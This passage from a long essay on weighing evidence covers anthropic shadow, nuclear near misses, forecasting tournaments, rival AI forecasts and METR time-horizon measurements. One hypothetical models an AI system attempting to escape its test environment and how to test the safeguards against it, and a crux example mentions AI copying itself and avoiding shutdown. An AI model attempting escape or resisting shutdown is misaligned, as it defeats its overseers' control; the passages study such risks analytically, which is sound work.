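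Thomas defends using humanity's survival as evidence by imagining Jill, a Martian whose species faces no risk of extinction. Jill studies Earth's history and learns that humanity has survived. She could have found a dead planet, so her finding is clearly evidence of a low eruption rate. Jack, who lives on Earth, can know all the same facts about both planets. The only thing he knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack, and the probability of that doesn't depend on the eruption rate. Jack should therefore reach the same estimate as Jill.

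The case for the shadow is appealing largely because of comparisons with ordinary selection effects, but Thomas shows that these comparisons can support or undermine it. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little about the diet from their long lives. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be excellent evidence that the diet helps. Both samples end up containing only survivors, but the evidence differs because the researcher chose only the first group for having survived.

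Thomas admits that his argument rests on a contested principle, that people should normally match their probabilities to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will exist. Some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world imply otherwise. A person could also reason as if their planet were drawn at random from all those that have lasted this long, which would remove the first row of the table and leave the shadow intact. But that means ignoring the fact that this particular planet survived, which seems hard to justify. An earlier essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concludes that the simple method of estimating risk is probably fine, but it raises the worry that it has missed something, since so many clever people accept the anthropic shadow argument.

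In 2019, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated the natural extinction risk from the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. That record is about a million times more probable if the annual risk is one in 100 million than if it is one in 14,000. They worried, however, that a species might need a long time to become able to study its own past. If it needed the full 200,000 years, and they took for granted that humanity had reached that stage, the record would be equally probable at either risk. Thomas replies that reaching that stage is itself evidence of a low risk, and counting it restores the factor of a million.

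The dispute makes almost no difference for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave someone to record them. Suppose an observer has a 90% chance of existing after one. Then 80 years without nuclear war favour an annual risk of 0.1% over 1% by 2.0 to 1 if we take the observer's existence for granted, as Ćirković and colleagues do, and by 2.1 to 1 if we don't.

### What a near miss adds

A record of survival alone does not show whether dangerous crises were rare or whether safeguards kept stopping them. The hazard rate is roughly the number of crises per year multiplied by the probability that safeguards fail in each one, so frequent crises with reliable safeguards can produce the same rate as rare crises with unreliable ones. The number of infections and their severity could offset each other in the same way in early COVID-19 data. A list of near misses provides separate evidence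 about how often crises occur and how likely safeguards are to fail.

Suppose there have been ten crises in 80 years and no disaster. If safeguards fail in 1% of crises, the probability that they work in all ten is 0.90, and if they fail in 10%, it is 0.35. The ten successes therefore favour the lower failure rate by about 2.6 to 1. But the number of crises is also evidence that crises are frequent. If crises follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events that occur at a steady rate, a count of ten favours an average of ten per 80 years over an average of three by about 150 to 1.

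To combine these effects, suppose that both averages and both failure rates start out equally plausible. The probability of at least one war in the next 80 years then depends on what a person has learned:

| What the person knows about the past 80 years | Probability of war in the next 80 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| There was no war | 18% |
| There were ten crises, with outcomes unknown | 36% |
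| There were ten crises and no war | 24% |

The list of ten crises will alarm someone who knew only that there had been no war, because it raises their estimate from 18% to 24%. Learning how the crises ended will reassure someone who had heard only that they happened, because it lowers their estimate from 36% to 24%. Both people reason correctly and reach the same figure. They react differently because the first compares the list with a peaceful history, while the second compares it with the wars that might have followed.

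### The nuclear close calls

Writers on nuclear history find both reassurance and warning in the same events. *Less Hollywood, More Car Crash*, an essay from CRASSH, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, says the good news is that most false alarms and provocations go no further, because "cool heads tend to prevail", and the bad news is that there have been so many.

*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report by the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, takes the alarming view. It says that the world "has, indeed, been lucky" and that individuals have several times prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. It describes at least 13 cases of near nuclear use since 1962, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 ‘disturbing’ nuclear near-misses*. How lucky the world has been depends on how dangerous those cases were. If each had a 10% chance of ending in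 nuclear use, the probability of escaping all 13 was 25%, which is fortunate but unremarkable. If each had a 50% chance, the probability was about one in 8,000. Surviving all 13 is therefore strong evidence against a 50% risk per case but only weak evidence against a 10% risk, since it favours a 1% risk over a 10% risk by about 3.5 to 1.

According to Baum and colleagues, Tertrais (2017) denies in *“On the brink”—really?* that any incident since the Second World War came close to nuclear war. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is also sceptical of the alarm, noting that innumerable crises have passed without nuclear use and that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably the Cuban missile crisis.

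Some of this disagreement is about individual events. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) reports that the Soviet Union sent four submarines to the Atlantic in October 1962, all with authority to launch a nuclear attack without orders from central command. American forces dropped depth charges on one of them, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Baum and colleagues report two versions of what followed. In one, the commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and an officer named Vasili Arkhipov refused to permit the launch. In the other, Arkhipov helped to calm Savitsky down, but the submarine was never close to firing. The peaceful outcome does little to decide between them, and historians can learn much more from testimony and documents. If the first version implies a 50% chance of launch and the second a 1% chance, the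 fact that nobody fired favours the second by only about 2 to 1.

The length of the list is no better guide, because it depends on what counts as a near miss. Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear war. Passing 60 equal tests of the safeguards would favour a 1% failure rate over a 10% rate by about 300 to 1, but these incidents were not equal tests. Hellman notes that a cooling pump in a power plant either works or fails, whereas crises lie on a continuum, and it is often hard to say which of two was more dangerous. Suppose that 13 of the 60 incidents each had a 1% chance of leading to war and the other 47 had none. The average failure rate is 1% on a list of just those 13 and about 0.2% on the full list, yet the total danger is the same. A longer list can make crises look more frequent and safeguards look more reliable because it includes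 milder events.

Secret incidents complicate the count further. Andrew Bennett argues that a fuller list of close calls could help establish a lower bound on nuclear risks, since governments keep some cases classified. It would certainly give a lower bound on the number of crises. The effect on the risk of war is smaller, because every newly revealed crisis is also one that ended without war. If all failure rates from 0 to 100% start out equally plausible, the expected failure rate after k successes is 1/(k + 2), and the estimated annual risk over an 80-year record is

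(k / 80) × 1/(k + 2)

This gives 1.1% for 13 crises and 1.2% for 60, and no number of successes can raise it above 1.25%. The starting assumption matters more than the extra 47 cases. Someone who initially expected the safeguards to fail in about 10% of crises, instead of 50%, could get 0.7% from the same 13.

Spencer Graves suggests modelling the time between incidents, estimating the probability that a repeat of each one would lead to war, and then combining the results. When a critic dismissed the second step as speculation, Graves replied that refusing to speculate amounts in practice to treating the probability as negligible. That is true of people who go on to ignore the risk, but others may decline to give a figure and still take precautions. His method at least shows readers where the judgement enters. Baum and colleagues chose not to estimate a probability from their 60 incidents,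 because experts disagree about how close each came to war.

More cases would help, but there may never be enough of the right kind. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) counts only a handful of crises since 1945 in which nuclear use was remotely plausible. Forecasters normally measure their accuracy by comparing many predictions with outcomes, which for nuclear war would require many nuclear attacks and near misses.

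## What near-term forecasts have revealed about long-range risk estimates

Forecasters can build a track record on questions that resolve within a few years, but not on nuclear wars. If the people most accurate on those short-term questions also tended to give high estimates of long-range risk, or low ones, that would be a reason to trust those estimates. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned that feedback about existential risk comes slowly and that good short-term proxies for it are hard to find.

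### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and most of the rest were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. FRI rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

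Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the first two rows of this table, and Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* gives the third:

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so the gap may partly reflect a general tendency to expect disaster. The gap may also reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

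Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They think this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, with little risk of embarrassing feedback.

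The lack of movement is weaker evidence of bias than this suggests. Bayesians with different priors should also continue to disagree if the evidence they exchange has a likelihood ratio near 1. Karger and colleagues add that people who were very worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. We would expect the same pattern from careful reasoners whose models differ only in an untested part. It is harder to explain in this way why the same people expected other participants' long-range estimates of AI risk to be higher than they were, because being right about AI would not excuse a mistake about what other participants think.

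### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in September 2025, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises them. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that assumed nothing would change.

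FRI then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Several explanations are possible, and what later scoring could show depends on which is correct.

Most of the questions did not divide the participants most concerned about AI from those least concerned. The two groups agreed to a surprising degree on 45 shorter-run indicators, and people who make the same forecasts get the same scores, regardless of who is right about 2100.

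Rare events add to this problem. FRI notes that many questions concerned improbable events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, which is partly why the no-change algorithm did well. Suppose a worried forecaster gives an improbable event a 2% chance and a sceptic gives it 0.5%. If it does not happen, the likelihood ratio is 0.995 / 0.98, or 1.015 in the sceptic's favour. If ten independent events like this all failed to happen, the combined ratio would favour the sceptic by only 1.16 to 1, even though the two forecasters' probabilities differed by a factor of four each time.

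The scores are also noisy. If r is the true correlation between forecasting skill and estimates of risk, the correlation in the data will be about

r × √(reliability of the accuracy scores × reliability of the risk estimates)

where reliability is the share of the variation that reflects lasting differences between people instead of luck or careless answers. With only 38 questions, many of them related, the reliability of the scores could be low. The risk estimates may be unreliable as well. In a separate public survey, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages produced estimates of extinction about a million times lower. An FRI employee expected this effect to be smaller among tournament participants, most of whom had thought about the subject before or were used to probabilities.

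If the true correlation is 0.3 and the two reliabilities are 0.25 and 0.8, the expected correlation in the data is 0.13. With 169 people, sampling error alone is about ±0.15, so a real and useful relationship could easily look like none.

Errors in different fields could also have cancelled out. Both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts gave higher forecasts than superforecasters for both, so they were closer on AI and further off on climate. For example, the median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air by machines in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes among experts and 0.32 million among superforecasters, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Someone who expects all technology to advance quickly would be more accurate on the AI questions but less accurate on the climate ones.

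Finally, skill at short-range forecasting may have no bearing on judgements about 2100. The present results can't distinguish this explanation from the others, but later results might. If noise is hiding a real relationship, the correlation should grow as more questions resolve, but it will stay near zero if the sides make similar forecasts on these questions and the new ones are of the same kind. FRI concludes only that short-range accuracy provides limited evidence "so far" about whose long-range estimates are most credible.

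For now, the best supported explanation is that the sides agreed, because the tournament's organisers observed this directly. It applies less well to questions about AI progress, on which the experts and superforecasters clearly disagreed.

### The four AI outcomes

Language models did much better than either group expected on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. In July 2025, AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what happened:

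| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the ratios gives about 65 to 1, or 6 bits, in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. That would be substantial evidence from four questions, but both groups forecast poorly. Multiplying the probabilities they gave to each outcome gives the full set a probability of about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'. A third view that had given each outcome a probability of 0.6 would be favoured over the experts' view, also by about 65 to 1.

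The figure of 65 also counts some evidence more than once, because faster progress in language models would make all four outcomes more likely. Suppose the two groups agreed about what fast progress would bring, thought slow progress would produce none of these outcomes, and disagreed only about how probable fast progress was. Each outcome would then have the same ratio, roughly 3 to 1, and so would all four together.

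The right figure probably lies between 3 and 65. Nobody can calculate it exactly without knowing what probability each group would have given the later outcomes after seeing the earlier ones. The table also combines the answers of many people, and multiplying group figures may not give the joint probability that any one of them would have accepted.

Even the full 65 to 1 concerns the speed of progress, so its effect on an estimate of catastrophe is limited by the link a person sees between the two. Suppose a superforecaster gave fast progress a probability of 0.1, and put the chance of extinction from AI at 2% if progress was fast and 0.2% if it was slow. The overall estimate is

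0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.38%

which matches the superforecasters' median. If the benchmark results convinced this person beyond doubt that progress was fast, the estimate would rise to 2%, about five times higher but still below the experts' 3%.

The results are therefore a good reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' views on how fast AI will improve. They are a weaker reason to adopt the experts' estimate of extinction risk, because much of the gap between the two groups' estimates may come from different beliefs about what capable AI would do.

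### Other surveys and the questions due in 2030

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found a similar pattern in a larger survey, in which 421 people forecast AI developments during 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts were close for most technical benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they forecast 40% and the result was 40.7%. They did worse on effects outside the laboratory, expecting three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion when it was actually $30.4 billion.

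People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups scored about equally. More accurate benchmark forecasts might not settle their dispute either. As Epoch AI points out, someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect a long wait for human-level AI, because they think benchmarks measure little of what matters. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who expects human-level AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away.

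The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 1% and experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts 9 to 1, but if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. On another question, both groups forecast that there will be about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so the outcome will do little to separate them.

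The Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people with very different estimates of AI risk to look for more informative questions. In a separate project, it planned to question a panel of experts repeatedly about AI progress.

### Two accounts that expect a similar near future

The same difficulty arises with two accounts of AI published in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society profoundly but gradually, as electricity did, because people and institutions take time to adopt new technology.

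In July 2025, some of these authors looked for strong near-term disagreements at a two-day workshop and found none. That November, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which the two sides set out what they agreed on. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Until it arrives, they expect AI to work mostly as a tool and to spread fairly gradually through the economy. They think AI systems could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

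Both sides also thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo's median date was then 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. The overlap may have shrunk since. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that its developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

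The deeper disagreements concern causes:

| Question | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Do high scores on research benchmarks show that AI will soon automate AI research? | Some are important evidence | They show little about real jobs |
| What happens when AI automates AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | Outside bottlenecks still limit it |
| Can developers build strong AGI in a laboratory? | Yes, probably within a decade | No, it needs long feedback from the real world |
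| Can other controls replace alignment, which means giving AI the aims its developers intend? | Only for weaker systems | Largely |

A shared prediction that comes true, such as the one about benchmarks, does not change the odds between the accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, some disappointed readers became more sympathetic to their view. Narayanan and Kapoor told them this was a mistake, and that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it either, because their account predicts slow effects on society even if capabilities advance rapidly.

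That is right for an ordinary product release, but evidence about capabilities could still weaken their account. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, repeatedly improving its own design. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A clear success at either task would count against them, even before strong AGI.

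The Second Thoughts blog originally stated that the two accounts "do not diverge" in their predictions until strong AGI. Lifland objected that, taken literally, this meant no evidence could separate them before then. He expected plenty of evidence, but thought it would need careful interpretation and worried that people would not change their minds. The blog's author agreed that the claim was too strong and changed it to say that the accounts do not diverge "much", which matters because small differences in their predictions add up.

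### What the grading of AI 2027 tests

*AI 2027* contains dated predictions, so its authors can compare it with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February 2026 that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of the results were:

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
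| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date a leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on how the graders combine such results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging all 15 equally gives 75%, and the median is 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to group the predictions by category so that computing power counts for less.

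In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at roughly 70 to 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, which may explain part of the increase. They also recorded misses. China had apparently not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described for mid-2026, and a survey showed no increase in public attention to AI.

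The graders treat the scenario as a timetable and measure how far behind schedule events are running, so a pace of 75% does not mean that the account has a 75% chance of being right. They calculate that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if the same pace continued, but this assumes that the later stages will follow in the same way, only more slowly. A reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one of fairly steady progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap afterwards, and the grades so far cover only the first.

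The missed details are not strong evidence against the broader view either. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that he and his coauthors wanted a scenario as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. A story with 15 independent details, each 80% likely, has only a 3.5% chance of getting them all right.

To use the grades as evidence for one account over the other, someone would also need to know how probable the same results were under *AI as Normal Technology*. When asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would be much like 2025. They do not offer a rival timetable because they think detailed scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview. As a result, there is no figure to compare with a good grade for *AI 2027*.

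Revenue could help distinguish the accounts, since slow adoption should hold it back. In comments on Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo said revenue had risen above the scenario's predictions since the February grading, and he took this as a sign that AI was having real effects. The blog's author replied that revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology but still lower than one would expect from benchmark scores, which fits the idea that businesses find AI hard to adopt. Both readings are reasonable. If each side forecast revenue in advance, we could tell how much the result favoured either account.

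The grading also leaves out most of what would make the scenario catastrophic. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo observed that they could rigorously grade claims about benchmarks and revenue, but had no similar way to grade the claim that a model is aligned. The grading also doesn't cover whether a superintelligent system would turn against people, because that comes later in the scenario.

### One record, several curves

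Many forecasts of AI progress extend the trend in models' 50% time horizons, which is measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) cautions that this is not how long the AI can work unaided. METR found that the horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and the larger set of tasks in its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) left that long-run figure unchanged. *METR Time Horizons* puts more recent growth higher, at about tenfold a year, and forecasts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

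Small changes in the rate of growth are hard to see in the record but make a large difference later. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours now and will next double in 110 days, which corresponds to tenfold growth a year. The later doublings might each take as long as the one before, or 10% longer, or 10% less time. Extending all three curves backwards and forwards gives these horizons, counting 40 hours as a working week and 2,000 as a working year:

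| Each doubling takes | One year ago | Now | Two years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 38 minutes | 12 hours | 12 working weeks |
| The same time | 72 minutes | 12 hours | 30 working weeks |
| 10% less than the last | 109 minutes | 12 hours | Nearly 8 working years |

METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so a measurement a year ago would not clearly rule out any of these curves, yet two years from now the highest curve is 32 times the lowest. Older data can help distinguish them if the same curve has applied throughout, because two years ago the three curves would have given 16 seconds, 7 minutes and 25 minutes.

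*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes to METR's actual results: steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth, and growth that levels off. All four were about equally well calibrated. Their logarithmic scores on held-out results give poor support for choosing one, because the gap between them shrank when more data were added. The scores first differed by at most about 6 points, which taken at face value is a ratio of 400 to 1. After Thomas Kwa of METR suggested using the older models as well, the largest difference fell to about 3 points, or 20 to 1. The choice of shape matters a great deal for the forecast, because the curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one working month, while the others all eventually do.

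The individual measurements are uncertain too. To find a model's horizon, METR fits the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the length of the task in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests how much depends on this choice for Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon that March, at about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the curve had to become flatter to allow for these failures. If it had passed every task under 15 minutes, which would have been a strictly better performance, the same method would have reduced its horizon to 9 hours.

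Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, and several predicted held-out tasks about as well as METR's own. Using only tasks that METR had kept private lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. It has about 230 tasks, and it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more; the other times are estimates. Most of these lower estimates of the horizon still fall within METR's wide confidence intervals, so they do not overturn the finding that horizons have grown rapidly.

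Better measurements of the horizon would still leave a gap between the trend and its consequences. Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now give more weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers. In their simplest model, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder requires an uplift of 20. The wait is then

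5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic gave a factor of 4, which Lifland and colleagues think is probably too high. With the other two figures unchanged, an uplift of 4 shortens the wait to 13 months and an uplift of 1.04 lengthens it to 44 months.

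Kokotajlo is somewhat encouraged that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him almost the same date. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were more independent, but all three use the same underlying model, and he chose the inputs for each. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledges that it may have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views.

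## How to find evidence that separates rival models

Most forecasts scored so far concerned matters on which both sides of the AI dispute roughly agreed. People who want to separate two models can do better by choosing the observation with the largest expected weight of evidence, a rule that follows from the mathematics of likelihood ratios.

The largest likelihood ratio an observation could produce is a poor guide to how well it will separate two hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis gives a striking event a probability of 2% and its rival gives it 0.02%. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 100 to 1. For a more ordinary event, the two probabilities are 70% and 30%, so the ratio is at most 2.3 to 1 in either direction. But for someone who considers the hypotheses equally likely, checking whether the ordinary event happens provides about 0.12 bits of information on average, while checking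 for the striking event provides about 0.009. The striking event will almost certainly not happen, and its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.98, which barely favors the rival.

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this way of valuing experiments in 1956. If a person gives a hypothesis a probability of p, their uncertainty in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The expected information from an experiment is the average amount by which its result will reduce this uncertainty. Unlike the weight of evidence, it depends on the prior. Someone who gave the first hypothesis only a 1% chance would expect to gain 0.005 bits from the duller event, compared with 0.12 bits for someone at even odds. But this person starts with only 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so the event would remove about 6% of it on average, compared with 12% at even odds.

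In his 1964 essay *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist John Platt advised scientists to list several hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one, run it, and repeat the process with the remaining hypotheses. He thought molecular biology and high-energy physics had advanced quickly because researchers in those fields did this systematically. Exclusion is the extreme case, in which a hypothesis gives the observed result a probability of zero. Few observations of epidemics, the climate or AI are so decisive, and the method cannot test a hypothesis that nobody listed. It is still useful to work out beforehand which hypothesis each possible result would count against.

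### Intervening, isolating and waiting

The best evidence to look for depends on why the models match on past data. If they are observationally equivalent, investigators have to intervene in the system. If errors in two parts of a model can cancel out, it helps to measure one part separately. If the models have only agreed so far, investigators can look for the earliest case in which their forecasts differ, or the easiest one to test.

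Suppose a company runs an AI system many times and wants to know why it rarely escapes from its test environment. Under one model, the system tries to escape in one run in 100 and the safeguards fail against one attempt in ten. Under the other, it tries in one run in ten and the safeguards fail against one attempt in 100. Both models predict one escape per 1,000 runs, so if failed attempts leave no trace, counting escapes will never separate the models.

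The company could instead order the system to try to escape 20 times. The safeguards would stop all 20 attempts with probability 0.12 under the first model and 0.82 under the second, so stopping all 20 would favour the second model by 6.7 to 1. This test of the safeguards doesn't depend on how often the system tries to escape by itself. However, a system under orders may try different methods from one acting on its own, and a part that works in isolation may fail in the full system.

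Waiting for forecasts to differ avoids that problem, because the observation comes from the real system. It also takes the least effort, but it works only if the forecasts differ before the catastrophe.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, designed a procedure called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to help intelligence analysts look for discriminating evidence. He described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). An analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst sets aside any item consistent with all of them, such as a fever when every illness under consideration can cause one, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

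The table should prevent the mistake that Doherty's students made with the pots, because completing a row requires considering more than one hypothesis. But controlled tests have been disappointing. In 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that the method reduced confirmation bias only among participants with no professional experience of intelligence analysis. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel reported in 2019 on an experiment with 50 intelligence analysts. Those trained in the method skipped some of its steps, the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent.

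Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami had compared the accuracy of analysts' probabilities a year earlier. Analysts using the method were better than untrained analysts at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. A statistical correction worked much better. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then combining the analysts' answers, reduced the average error by 61%.

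One possible reason for the method's poor results is that "consistent" is too coarse a category. An item with a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.3 under another is consistent with both, so an analyst might set it aside. But five independent items like this would together favour the first hypothesis by 243 to 1. Analysts could preserve this information by writing a probability in each cell, but they would still have to judge whether the items were independent.

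### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The most thorough search for discriminating evidence about AI risk was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together on how to resolve their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to its tournament. The project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in fields the tournament covered. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and members of the effective altruism community recommended most of the concerned group.

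The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. These were the median estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

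| Group | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited how governments or the public had responded to AI, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues think misunderstanding probably isn't the main cause of the dispute, because each group could list most of the other's best arguments. The lists had at least one gap. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics themselves made the reverse argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Which argument seems more natural depends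 on which outcome a person treats as the default.

The groups were much closer on some long-range questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The median sceptic put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as extinction, at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when the danger will come, and questions that resolve by 2030 can provide only a little evidence about that.

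### Scoring possible cruxes

Participants and staff proposed about 250 cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. Almost all were to resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event, C, and the probability of catastrophe, U, if C happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of U if C did not happen.

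They scored each question by its value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their own estimate. Their worked example matches Lindley's expected information:

P(C) × D(P(U | C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C) ‖ P(U))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two forecasts of U. In the example, a person puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will show behaviour aimed at copying itself and avoiding shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of the risk would rise to 28% if it does and fall to 15.7% if it does not. On average, the answer would give her 0.015 bits of information about the catastrophe, about 2% of the 0.72 bits she would get from learning for certain whether it will happen. The question ranked among the concerned group's best.

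A separate measure, value of discrimination, is two people's present disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by how much each person's logarithmic score would improve by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. The value is positive if the answer should reduce their disagreement and negative if it should increase it.

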